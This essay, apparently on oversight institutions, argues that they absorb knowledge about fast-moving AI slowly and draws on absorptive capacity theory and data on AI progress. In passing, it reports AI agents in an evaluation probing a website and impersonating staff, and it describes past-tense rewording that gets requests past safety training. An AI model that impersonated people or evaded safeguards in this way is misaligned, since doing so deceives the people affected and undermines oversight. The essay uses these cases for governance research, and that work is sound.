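# What limits the rate at which oversight institutions can learn about fast-moving AI

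## Who oversees AI and what they must keep learning

AI oversight means judging whether an artificial intelligence system is acceptable and acting on that judgement. Regulators, government testing bodies, outside auditors and the firms that use AI systems all do this work, and the term *oversight institution* covers all of them. The systems they judge change within months, especially the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, so an institution that learns slowly ends up judging systems that people have stopped using. Its findings about one model may not hold for that model's successor.

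Governments decide whether a developer may release or sell a system. In the European Union, the main law is the AI Act, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page explains how it sorts systems by use. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It allows high-risk uses under certain conditions, and these uses include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Britain's AI Security Institute is also a government overseer, but it tests models and advises ministers rather than licensing systems.

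Outside auditors judge whether a developer's claims about its own model are justified. METR, an American nonprofit, tests frontier models and reviews the risk reports that developers write about them. A developer may make its claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The claim may also come from a company's safety framework, which describes how the company will manage risk as its models improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. The commitments in these frameworks are often conditional, such as a promise to restrict access to a model if it turns out to have a dangerous capability. An auditor then has to check the company's claims about both the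 model and the restriction.

A firm that deploys AI faces the narrower question of whether a system is fit for one use in one place. For example, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for an employee. A hospital or a bank has more at stake but faces the same kind of decision. This decision is separate from the other two, because a model can be lawful to sell and its developer's safety case can be sound, but it may still be the wrong tool for writing discharge letters.

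### What there is to learn

To make any of these decisions, an institution has to know what AI systems can do, how they fail, how people use them and which safeguards work. In practice these are separate subjects, and an institution can know a lot about one and almost nothing about another.

Capabilities get the most attention. A recent example comes from computer security. Software makers publish fixes before they reach users' machines, and an attacker can study a fix to work out the flaw. This used to take a lot of time and skill, or special access to a restricted model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no human help. A regulator that had based its view of this risk on restricted models would have needed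 to revise it.

Knowing what a model can do is not enough to predict how it will fail. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on benchmarks (standardized tests for AI models) as their more reliable counterparts. Other failures appear only when a model acts on its own. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in October 2026, during a third-party evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs, AI agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data.

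How AI is used is harder to observe from outside. A small number of models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, often outside the developer's country, and Bengio and colleagues note that even developers have trouble tracking all the applications. Testers cannot try every use before release, and they may not think of the ones that later matter.

Overseers also need to know how well safeguards work. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, and in recent research it kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. But these results come from experiments, and Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well risk management works in practice, partly because so few organizations report incidents. Of the four areas,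 this may be the one with the weakest evidence, and it is the one that an auditor checking a safety case depends on most.

An institution has learned something, in the sense used here, only when it can act on it. For example, some current rules decide which duties apply to a developer by how much computing power went into training its model. Developers have since made large gains by letting models use more computing power while they answer, which a training threshold does not count. Even if everyone on a regulator's staff knows this, the regulator has not learned it until it can move the threshold, add another trigger, or send the model for testing anyway. Management researchers call the ability to recognize outside knowledge, take it in and use it *absorptive capacity*.

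### How fast the systems change

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since that release. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. Thirteen reasoning models set new records between September 2024 and June 2026, an average of one every seven or eight weeks.

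On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Epoch scored at 174, up from the previous best of 169. Epoch's trend line predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174, so the new score is at the top of the range. This could mean that progress has sped up again, but Bogaart and colleagues call it "just one data point". Epoch had also changed its scoring method a few days earlier, although the change moved the scores of stronger models by only about a point on average.

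For an overseer, the most useful number here is probably the seven or eight weeks. If an auditor needs three months to arrange access, run its tests and write them up, at least one stronger model is likely to be on the market by the time the findings come out. Some of the findings will carry over to that model and some will not, and the index does not show how many.

The index is a poor guide to much else that overseers need to know. Its points do not measure risk, and they average over fields in which a model may perform differently. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. A high score also does not mean that a model is fit for a job, since the two models at the top of the index were among the six that fell short of Epoch's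 employee standard.

A measure closer to real use is the Remote Labor Index, which tracks how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, to a quality that a client would accept. At its release, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026 that Anthropic has since replaced. The completion rate had grown about sixfold, but the agent still failed most projects. A firm deploying AI would plan badly if it considered only the low completion rate or only the growth.

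Price also matters to overseers because it determines how many people can get hold of a capability. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for $0.0004 a question.

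The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. This pattern makes oversight harder because a capability spreads fastest in the months just after it appears, when institutions have had the least chance to study it.

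It is less certain that the 13-fold figure holds beyond its benchmarks. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the fuller account, uses five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) differs most. Its index of posted prices, adjusted for model quality, fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price buyers pay per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used (the fragments of text by which developers bill) faster than the price per token fell.

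These results measure different things, so they don't conflict. The price of a fixed, familiar level of performance falls sharply each year, but the price of a whole piece of work from a current model may not. The first price matters to oversight institutions when they ask who else can now afford a capability. When they budget for their own tests, especially tests in which an agent carries out long tasks, Zhu's per-task result looks like the safer guide, and it would be unwise to count on testing becoming 13 times cheaper every year. Precise figures for the pace of AI also deserve some suspicion, even when the direction is clear. Zhu found that leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination, where the questions may have appeared in training data, hardly changed the ranking of models but shifted the price index by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the measured fall.

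### The pacing problem

Law and institutions usually change more slowly than the technology they govern. Scholars of regulation call this the *pacing problem*, and AI is a severe case. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The AI Act gives a rough sense of scale. Its first eight prohibitions took effect in February 2025, when the record on Epoch's index stood at 143. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026, with the record at 174.

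Some laws go out of date faster than others. A threshold set in units of training compute depends on a particular way of building models and loses its meaning when developers find another, whereas a ban on social scoring means much the same whatever the models can do. But officials must be able to recognize a breach of even a lasting ban. To apply the Act's prohibition on harmful manipulation by AI, for example, they have to know what manipulation by a current system looks like.

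A government that acts early on AI may entrench a measure that does not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the *evidence dilemma*. Faster learning would reduce both risks, which is a good reason to treat the speed of learning as a problem in its own right rather than as a by-product of slow parliaments. Auditors and firms that deploy AI can also fall behind, even though they pass no laws. Bengio and colleagues include research and academic institutions among those that struggle to produce evidence about AI risks in time.

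Their own report, for example, came out in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. That is quick for a document with guidance from more than 30 countries and international organizations, but by the end of February two more models had taken the record on Epoch's index.

Oversight institutions have plenty of published material to learn from, so a shortage of it is not the obvious reason for their delay. The international report cites more than a thousand sources, and Epoch AI published at least eight new reports and data analyses between 4 and 18 November 2026. Some of the most valuable information stays with the developers, who know what data they trained on and what went wrong, and who have stronger systems in-house than the ones they sell. This secrecy explains part of the delay, but it cannot explain the continued use of thresholds based on training compute, because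 OpenAI showed publicly in September 2024 that a model could improve by using more compute while it answered. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that some current governance approaches still used these thresholds, and that the newer technique may make them less effective.

Most of the research relevant to why learning is slow when information is abundant concerns commercial firms, which have tried for decades to keep up with technology that others invented. A regulator has no product to sell and no competitors whose progress would show that it has fallen behind, so the findings may apply only partly to oversight institutions.

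## What absorptive capacity means for an oversight institution

Absorptive capacity began as an explanation of why some firms use knowledge available to all of them better than others do. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. Earlier studies had found that firms with their own research and development (R&D) were better at using outside information. Cohen and Levinthal concluded that R&D both produces inventions and gives a firm knowledge that lets it understand other people's inventions. They called this knowledge *prior related knowledge*, which can range from a shared vocabulary to familiarity with the latest results in a field.

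Suppose a government testing body learns, as Bengio and colleagues report, that putting a harmful request in the past tense can get it past a model's safety training. The body recognizes the finding's value when it sees that the finding bears on its own tests, which may contain only present-tense requests. It assimilates the finding by working out why the rewording succeeds and which others might do the same. It applies the finding by adding reworded requests to its tests, or by rejecting a developer's claim about a safeguard that the developer tested without such requests.

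Cohen and Levinthal wrote of both "information" and "outside knowledge", and van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003), in *Absorptive Capacity*, recommend using "knowledge" throughout. The choice of word matters for oversight because a regulator can receive information, such as a table of benchmark scores, in an afternoon, but needs much longer to know whether the scores bear on the safety of a hospital's software.

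An organization's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its employees can absorb. One person may understand a new result perfectly, but the organization gains nothing until the result reaches someone who can use it.

Zahra and George (2002), in *Absorptive capacity*, gave this gap between understanding and use more emphasis by dividing the process into four capabilities. *Potential absorptive capacity* consists of *acquisition*, which is identifying and obtaining outside knowledge, and *assimilation*, which is analysing and understanding it. *Realized absorptive capacity* consists of *transformation*, which is changing routines so that new knowledge can combine with old, and *exploitation*, which is using the result to improve what the organization does. A testing body that has read and understood the past-tense finding has shown potential capacity, but if its tests are the same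 a year later, it has not realized any of that capacity.

In *Absorptive Capacity* (2007), Todorova and Durisin objected to Zahra and George's version, and two of their objections affect how the idea applies to oversight. One is that it dropped "recognizing the value" as a separate step. Organizations often fail to see that outside knowledge matters, especially when it has no bearing on what their main customers currently want. A regulator might similarly overlook a finding that concerns none of its open cases.

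The other objection concerns transformation, which Todorova and Durisin treat as an alternative to assimilation rather than the step after it. An organization can assimilate new knowledge that fits its existing beliefs, but it has to change those beliefs before it can understand knowledge that doesn't fit. The past-tense trick fits easily into what testers already know about evading safeguards. The discovery that models improve when they use more computing power to answer was harder to fit in, because rules based on training compute rested on the assumption that training largely fixes what a model can do.

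This objection weakens the distinction between potential and realized capacity, since an organization may need to transform its thinking before it can understand something. The two terms are still useful for describing where knowledge gets stuck, provided they aren't treated as a fixed sequence. Todorova and Durisin also wanted the theory to include power relationships and feedback, both of which matter for public bodies.

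### Access, experts, legal power and money

Expert staff, legal powers, a budget and access to models all help an institution learn, and they are easier to count than learning itself. Tran (2026) calls the gap between having such resources and using them the "conversion problem" in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works relevant to national control over AI. Four imaginary institutions show how wide the gap can be.

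The first is a regulator with full access to a developer's model, including its weights (the numbers that training produces), training records and incident logs. Nobody on its staff has ever trained or tested a model. The logs may contain a serious incident, but the staff could not tell it from a routine error. Cohen and Levinthal compare this to learning a language, where the learner must first build up the knowledge that the words refer to before hearing them is useful. More access would only give this regulator more to sort through. It might even do harm, since the developer could truthfully say that it had disclosed everything and that the regulator had raised no concerns. A bigger budget would help once the regulator had used it to hire or train competent staff, which takes time.

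Another institution has plenty of competent people, but they all work in one technical unit whose reports no decision-maker reads. Cohen and Levinthal call such a unit a *gatekeeper* because it follows outside developments and translates them for everyone else. They point out that a skilled gatekeeper is not enough, because the people it informs need enough background to understand what they are told. Doubling the size of the unit would not solve this problem. They also doubt that a single gatekeeper works well when technology changes quickly and unpredictably, because no one can say in advance which part of the organization will need a given piece of knowledge. They would instead expose a wider range of staff to outside sources.

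Even when decision-makers read and understand new information, they may have reasons not to act on it. Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues (2008), in *Absorptive Capacity*, followed a British internet company of about 200 people that took over ten struggling IT businesses in three years. The first four takeovers brought equipment and customers, and nobody had to change how they worked. The fifth company was better at looking after existing customers. The training manager wanted to copy its methods, while the sales manager defended cold calling. Senior management backed the training manager, the company merged its sales and service teams, and the sales manager left. Easterby-Smith and colleagues conclude that the company's ability to appreciate outside knowledge depended on what its people already knew and wanted, but putting that knowledge to use depended on old debates and internal politics.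 This is a single case from a small firm, though it is easy to imagine the same quarrel in a regulator whose senior staff had built their careers on a testing method that no longer works.

A well-informed body with no power to act is harder to judge because it is unclear what would count as applying its knowledge. Britain's AI Security Institute can choose what to test and what to tell ministers, and METR can publish a critical review. It seems fairest to judge such bodies by the decisions they can make. On that basis, a purely advisory institute could have excellent absorptive capacity while the country's system of oversight still failed to respond to what the institute knew. Tran calls the missing link *authoritative corrigibility*, meaning whether evidence can reach a body with the power to demand a response and carry out a correction.

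Distinguishing power from capacity helps in choosing a remedy. Staff training will not give an advisory body the power to stop a release. Tran notes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to exercise them. New legislation will not give such a regulator the expertise to read a safety case. But power and capacity affect each other over time. Cohen and Levinthal cite research showing that manufacturing experience helps a firm recognize useful information about its products. An oversight body that never makes a decision and never sees the consequences probably misses some of the learning that comes from such experience.

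The last of the four institutions learns quickly, passes its knowledge to the people who decide and has the power to act, but nearly everything it knows comes from the companies it oversees. Its staff used to work for them, and they read the companies' reports and use the companies' terms. This regulator could still have high absorptive capacity under the 1990 definition, which does not require the knowledge to be true or complete. That omission often does little harm when the definition is applied to a firm, because poor sales tend to expose a product built on a mistaken idea, but a regulator that wrongly accepts a developer's account of a safeguard may not find out for years.

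An oversight institution can become more receptive to developers than to other sources without anyone being dishonest. Cohen and Levinthal observe that a shared specialist language makes communication within a group easier but can cut the group off from other sources. They cite a study in which project teams communicated less with outsiders the longer their members had worked together. Similarly, a regulator that shares the developers' language will find their reports easy to absorb but may struggle to use a complaint from a patients' group. Cohen and Levinthal recommend mixing people from different backgrounds who have enough in common to understand one another. For an oversight institution, assimilating information also has to include being able to check a claim and reject it.

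### From firms to public bodies

The "commercial ends" in the definition don't apply to an oversight institution, so it lacks the feedback that comes with them. A firm that misreads a new technology loses sales, and its managers can see the loss even if they do not understand the cause. In Cohen and Levinthal's account, firms with modest absorptive capacity look for new ideas mainly after failing on a measure such as profit or market share. Zahra and George call an event that sets off learning an *activation trigger*.

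Falling profits show a firm that it is doing badly, but an AI regulator has no equivalent signal. When it keeps a dangerous system off the market, nothing visible happens, so it is very hard to tell whether a year without accidents reflects competence or luck. Serious failures are easier to see, but a regulator that waits for them learns only after the harm is done. Firms that deploy AI can see errors, costs and unhappy customers, so the commercial research should apply most easily to them.

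*Absorptive Capacity in a Non-Market Environment* (Harvey, Skelcher and colleagues, 2010) nevertheless concludes that the concept has value for public organizations. The article reviews theory and method and offers propositions for others to test, so it argues for research but doesn't provide evidence that the theory works. *Developing Absorptive Capacity Theory for Public Service Organizations* (Butler and Ferlie, 2019) summarizes one of its main points, that British reforms had put public agencies under market-like pressure by making them answerable for their performance, with penalties that included intervention from above.

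An AI regulator only partly resembles other public bodies. *Absorptive capacity*, a related chapter by Harvey, Jas and colleagues (2010), describes how public bodies respond to evidence that they are performing badly. Some try to improve, and others challenge the measures. Both responses depend on someone having measured their performance. Schools, hospitals and police forces have inspectors and league tables, but an AI regulator is itself the inspector, and there may be no league table for the quality of its judgements.

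Butler and Ferlie provide some of the evidence that the 2010 article called for. They studied two English public agencies, under the pseudonyms Middle England Police and Middle England Local Education Partnership, through action research, in which researchers help bring about the change they study. Academics and project managers together developed a tool for mapping the people, structures and processes involved in a project, including those likely to obstruct it, and for planning how to win over opponents. The researchers conducted 41 interviews between 2009 and 2012 and also drew on workshops, conferences and project meetings.

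The police manager responsible for automatic number-plate recognition used the tool to get resources for two camera systems. Over the next two years the systems flagged 646,172 and 423,285 vehicles of interest, and the tool spread to two other departments. Staff at the education partnership spoke well of the tool, but there was no performance to measure because a new government closed the national school-building programme that paid for their project.

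From these cases Butler and Ferlie revised Zahra and George's four capabilities into four stages: *co-creation*, *testing*, *metamorphosis* and *diffusion*. The agencies helped to make the knowledge, tried it out, altered it to fit their work and passed it on, rather than simply acquiring it finished from outside. Zahra and George held that realized capacity begins at transformation, but Butler and Ferlie argue that it can develop at every stage. It depends on people, often middle managers, who can turn *curbing routines*, which hinder innovation, into *enabling routines*, which help it. For example, the police manager had feared that the project would be "just theory and academia". The researchers avoided academic language, a former car-industry project manager coached him, and he set himself a deadline for getting the cameras installed.

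The study shows in detail how a public body can take up an outside idea, but it is weak evidence for the theory as a whole. It covers only the two of the wider project's seven organizations that adopted the tool, so it can't compare them with the five that didn't. Butler and Ferlie applied absorptive capacity theory after they had collected the data. The vehicle counts have no earlier figures for comparison, and they show that the cameras worked, not that the police had become better at learning. A project-planning tool also changes much more slowly than a frontier AI model.

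Other public-sector work has similar limits. *Absorptive capacity and market orientation in public service provision* (Hodgkinson, Hughes and Hughes, 2012) uses a national survey of 1,060 leisure providers. *Special Measures for Quality and Challenged Providers*, the plan for an evaluation of struggling hospital trusts, applies absorptive capacity to how the trusts improve. This research gives good grounds for thinking that the concept makes sense without a profit motive. But these organizations deliver services, so the research provides little evidence about how quickly a regulator can learn to judge someone else's technology.

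### Measuring it

In *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, Lane, Koka and Pathak (2006) examined 289 papers from 14 journals and argued that researchers studying firms had come to treat the concept as a thing that no longer needed examining. Easterby-Smith and colleagues report that only 64 of the papers discussed the concept fully and just four made a significant attempt to extend it. Most citations of Cohen and Levinthal were passing references. Lane and colleagues also found that the research had come to focus mainly on R&D and to neglect other knowledge, such as management techniques.

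When researchers measure absorptive capacity, they often use R&D spending or patents. Cohen and Levinthal had a good reason to look at R&D. If firms do research partly to learn, their spending should respond to how much there is to learn and how hard it is to learn, and they could test this across industries. But this does not mean that the firm with the biggest R&D budget absorbs the most. Van den Bosch and colleagues observe that the data available influences which causes of absorptive capacity researchers study, which may help explain why such a rough measure has lasted.

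A regulator's spending on its own investigations would be an even worse proxy for absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal's reasoning depends on firms choosing how much to spend based on what they could gain by learning, but a regulator's budget may reflect what a finance ministry was willing to pay. National statistics are not a good proxy either. Tran compared the United States, China and France using indicators from the OECD, the IMF and the World Bank, and found that the indicators show differences in resources but very little about whether institutions correct their decisions.

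A more direct measure would be the time from the disclosure of a new fact to an institution's correct assessment of it. Some governance approaches still relied on training-compute thresholds 17 months after OpenAI had demonstrated another route to better performance. That interval does not show who was slow, because a regulator's experts may have understood the problem within a week and then waited for legislators to change the rule. It would help to record separately when someone first noticed the fact, when the institution reached a written judgement, when that judgement reached someone with the power to act, and when that person acted.

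Even with four dates, the measure would miss a lot. It counts from disclosure, so it excludes whatever developers don't disclose. If the institution draws up its own list of facts, it will leave out the ones it never noticed, which may be the most serious. Someone also has to decide which assessments were correct, perhaps years later and with better evidence. A regulator that merely repeated what developers told it would look fast and accurate whenever the developers were right. Staff who knew they were being timed might rush their judgements or choose easy questions.

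Other measures would cover some of these gaps:

| Possible measure | What it would capture | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the institution's own investigation | Effort that may build understanding | Whether anyone learned anything |
| Number and experience of technical staff | The supply of people who can interpret new results | Whether their knowledge reaches a decision |
| Share of internal findings that change a test, rule or decision | Movement from understanding to use | Findings that rightly changed nothing, and findings the institution failed to make |
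| Accuracy of predictions about new models | Understanding before the answer is public | Failures that nobody thought to predict |
| Performance on planted cases, where outsiders supply a model with a known flaw | Recognition and assimilation, with a correct answer to compare against | Unfamiliar kinds of flaw, and how managers would act under real pressure |

Planted cases look like the most promising way to distinguish a regulator that understands AI from one that has absorbed the industry's view. The organizers could give staff a flawed model with a reassuring but false safety case, and see whether they accept the safety case. Running the same exercise at several institutions would also allow a comparison that budgets and staff numbers do not. The organizers would need to update the exercise often, because a flaw that was hard to find in one generation of models could be common knowledge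 by the next.

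## How existing knowledge sets the speed of new learning

What an institution already knows largely determines how fast it can learn something new. Cohen and Levinthal took this idea, the core of their theory, from psychological research on memory. People store a new item by linking it to concepts they already have, so a person with more concepts, and finer distinctions between them, has more to link it to. These links also help the person recall and use the item later.

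Someone who has tested many safeguards will probably group the past-tense trick with other rewordings that keep a request's meaning, which gives her a reason to try the future tense too. A colleague who has never tested a safeguard would have less reason to try it, because she would see the trick only as an odd fact about grammar.

*Prior related knowledge* also includes methods of solving problems and an awareness of who knows what, inside the organization and outside it.

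### What programming students show about transfer

Cohen and Levinthal illustrate the idea with a 1984 experiment in which Anderson, Farrell and Sauers compared students learning LISP as their first programming language with students who already knew Pascal. The Pascal students learned LISP much more effectively, partly because they better understood what programming concepts mean. A student who already knows what a function is, for example, only has to learn how to write one in LISP.

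Practice may produce a result like this by making people better at learning in general, or by leaving them with less to learn. The psychologist William Estes favoured the second explanation. Which one is right matters for hiring. If learning were a general skill, a regulator could recruit quick learners from any field and expect them to catch up. On Estes's view, even clever recruits from other fields would be slow at first, because they would have more to learn than someone who had already trained or tested models.

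A little knowledge of one subject may not help people learn the next. In Wu and Anderson's *Knowledge Transfer among Programming Languages*, people who knew LISP had a significant advantage in learning PROLOG, and those who knew LISP better seemed to learn PROLOG faster. Kurland, Pea and colleagues (1986) spent a year studying high school students who were learning to program. After two years of classes, many of the students still had only a rudimentary understanding, and their experience did not appear to help them in other subjects with a similar formal structure. Cohen and Levinthal cite older work by Harlow, which found that when people stop practising one type of problem before they have mastered it, little transfers to the next. A two-day course on AI would probably teach a regulator's case officers too little to help with their later learning.

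These experiments were on individual students. Cohen and Levinthal extend the principle to organizations by arguing that an organization learns through its members.

### Depth and diversity

Overseers of AI rarely know which field the next important development will come from, so hiring specialists in only one area is risky. Recently they have had to learn about cheap automated attacks on web browsers, warm-sounding models that gave worse medical advice, and a steep fall in the price of AI capability. These findings come from computer security, psychology and economics. A testing body full of security specialists would have understood the browser attacks quickly but might have missed the other two.

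Cohen and Levinthal therefore recommend that an organization hold a mixture of knowledge. Some should be very close to the new material, so that staff can understand it in detail. Some should be more diverse but still related, so that staff are more likely to know something relevant to an unexpected development. Diverse knowledge also lets people combine ideas that specialists would keep apart.

When the budget is fixed, covering more fields means hiring fewer experts in each. If an institution hires twelve people from twelve different fields, one of them will recognize almost any new finding, but nobody else can check that person's reading of it, and the twelve may struggle to understand one another. Cohen and Levinthal give no formula for the right balance, but they warn against superficial breadth and point to Japanese firms that moved research staff into marketing or manufacturing, often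 for several years. An AI regulator might similarly send a model tester to work on hospital inspections for a year or two, rather than to a seminar about them.

Routine work does little to broaden people's knowledge. Staff who run the same test every month become very good at it but learn little else. An organization can also keep using an inferior method because practice has made it work tolerably well, a problem management researchers call a competency trap. Consultants can add breadth more quickly, but Cohen and Levinthal doubt that an organization can simply buy knowledge that has to fit closely with its own work.

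### The 1989 model

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, expressed the relationship between own research and outside knowledge as an equation:

z = M + γ(θS + T)

In the version Dreyfus restates in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, z is the knowledge a firm adds to its stock in one period, so the equation describes a rate of learning. M is the firm's own research. S is the research of all other firms in the industry, and θ is the share of it that leaks out or becomes public. T is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities. γ is the share of the knowledge from both these outside sources that the firm can absorb, between 0 and 1.

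For an oversight institution, z is the usable knowledge it gains in, say, a year, and M is its own investigation. S is what developers and others find out, θ is the share of S they disclose, and T is public research. γ is the share of the available outside knowledge that the institution can absorb. It rises with M, with diminishing returns, and falls as the difficulty of the material, β, increases.

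Because γ multiplies everything in the brackets, an institution with a γ of zero gains no knowledge from outside, however much developers publish. Cohen and Levinthal argued that public information seems free only to firms that have already paid to develop the ability to use it, whereas economists had often treated it as free to anyone who wanted it.

The 1989 model allows many formulas for γ. A simple one for illustration is γ = M/(M + β). If the outside pool, θS + T, is 100 units, the model gives these values of z:

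| Own investigation (M) | z when β = 10 | z when β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 43.3 |
| 30 | 105 | 90 |
| 40 | 120 | 106.7 |

An institution with 30 units of its own investigation (M = 30) and fairly hard material (β = 20) absorbs 30/50, or 60%, of an outside pool of 100 units. Adding those 60 units to its own 30 gives a total (z) of 90. Raising M to 40 increases the share absorbed to two thirds and z to 106.7. With easier material (β = 10), the same increase in M raises z from 105 to 120.

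The institution ends up with less knowledge in total when the material is harder, but it gains more from extra investigation. Ten more units of investigation (M) add 16.7 to its knowledge (z) when the material is hard and 15 when it is easy. The gain is smaller for easy material because the institution would have absorbed most of it anyway.

This pattern reverses at low values of M. An institution that raises M from 0 to 10 gains 60 units if the material is easy and only 43.3 if it is hard. With this formula, difficulty raises the value of an extra unit of investigation only where M is greater than β. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that it always does. In *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, Leahy and Neary (2007) find this plausible when difficulty is low, but not as absorption approaches the impossible, because research cannot then help a firm absorb anything. With Dreyfus's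 exponential curve for γ, the effect also changes sign where own research equals difficulty.

An oversight body that starts with almost no knowledge of AI is below the threshold. The harder its subject, the less it learns from its first efforts, and its managers may reasonably wonder whether AI expertise is worth the money. An established body facing the same difficulty has a reason to spend more, which could widen the gap between the two. A new body may therefore have reason to begin with easier material, such as incident reports, before it tries to assess a developer's research on the inner workings of models.

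The same table also contains an encouraging result for beginners. With β at 20, the first ten units of investigation add 43.3 to z, compared with 16.7 for going from 30 to 40. But this result depends on the formula chosen for γ. If γ were M²/(M² + β²), which rises slowly at first, an institution with 2 units of investigation would have a z of about 3, instead of the 11 given by the simpler formula. The slower curve seems closer to tasks like reading a safety case, where someone has to know quite a lot before any of it makes sense. The model doesn't determine which curve fits a real regulator.

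The equation also shows why disclosure and investigation each make the other more valuable. If S is 200, θ is 0.3 and T is 40, the pool is again 100. A new disclosure law that raises θ to 0.5 adds 40 to the pool. With β at 20, an institution with 30 units of its own investigation gains 24 from the law, but one with 5 units gains only 8.

These figures probably overstate how much small institutions absorb. Leahy and Neary point out that in the 1989 model, the share a firm absorbs does not depend on the amount of outside research. If that amount doubled, the institution with 5 units of investigation would still absorb 20% of it. They contrast this with a formula from Kamien and Zang, in which usable outside research grows more slowly than the total. In one case of that formula (difficulty 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 30 units of own research), doubling outside research from 100 to 200 units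 raises the usable part from about 27 to 39, so the share falls from 27% to 19%. Dreyfus adds that finding the knowledge takes resources. He concludes that search and own research each make the other more productive, and that without search, the ability to absorb is irrelevant. If AI researchers publish twice as much, a regulator with the same staff should therefore expect to learn somewhat more, but well under twice as much.

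### Lockout

The model covers a single period, so it does not show what happens to an institution that falls behind and stays there. In their 1990 paper, Cohen and Levinthal describe an extreme case called *lockout*, in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again be able to take in new information from it, however valuable.

"Absorptive Capacity" (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) assumes that learning is cumulative. What a firm learns this year makes next year's learning cheaper, and a firm that skips this year must spend more later to reach the same level. The paper quotes Robert Reich on Monsanto's decision to stop making a type of silicon: "once off the technological escalator it's difficult to get back on."

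They then argue that a firm needs the same knowledge to recognize that a development matters. New technologies usually show early signs of their importance, but only people with some background can interpret those signs. When the first reasoning models came out in 2024, someone who had trained models could see a problem for rules based on training compute, while someone without that background may have seen only chatbots that took longer to reply.

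These two premises imply that an institution that stays out of a field may not notice that it should invest in it. It continues to think the field is unimportant because it misses the evidence to the contrary. If it finds out later, catching up will require a larger investment, and it may reasonably decide that it is too late. Cohen and Levinthal call it an irony that a firm needs some absorptive capacity to appreciate its value.

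An organization's goals can strengthen the effect. Cohen and Levinthal argue that expert firms set their targets by what the technology makes possible, while less expert firms wait for bad results before acting. An AI regulator with little expertise might meet its goal of clearing cases on time every year and conclude that it needs no more expertise.

Still, the premises don't justify "never", because cumulative learning makes catching up harder but not impossible. The effort required also keeps growing only if a latecomer must learn everything it missed, and in AI it can skip a good deal. A testing body founded today, for example, does not need to learn the quirks of models from 2022.

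Aghion and Jaravel (2015) discuss a similar question about poor countries in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*. They describe an "advantage of backwardness": a country far behind the technological frontier makes a bigger jump each time it adopts a frontier technology. But a wider gap may also take more skilled workers to close, so the jumps may come less often. Whether a country converges or stagnates depends on which effect is stronger. They add that when absorptive capacity (the ability to use outside knowledge) is low enough, more outside knowledge may not increase the private incentive to build that capacity. If that holds for regulators too, publishing more AI research would do little to help those that most need to learn.

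There is also evidence that firms try harder when they are behind. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites three studies in which the firm that was behind tried to catch up. But those firms could see from their rivals' products that they were behind, and an AI regulator lacks that signal.

Competition can also remove slow firms. Cohen and Levinthal note that slow and fast firms can coexist for long only where there is some slack. In an industry such as semiconductors, they write, only the firms that pursue new technology aggressively seem to survive. A regulator has a legal monopoly on its job, so competition can't remove it. Regulators may therefore be no more likely than firms to fall into lockout, but they could stay in it for much longer.

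Recruitment may make the problem worse. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel writes that regulators struggle to hire specialists because private employers pay more. Skilled people also tend to go where other skilled people already are, which makes a regulator with no experts unattractive to the first one it tries to hire. Aghion and Jaravel report that when American states spent more on education, migration of skilled workers from less to more advanced states accounted for nearly 40% of the total effect on growth.

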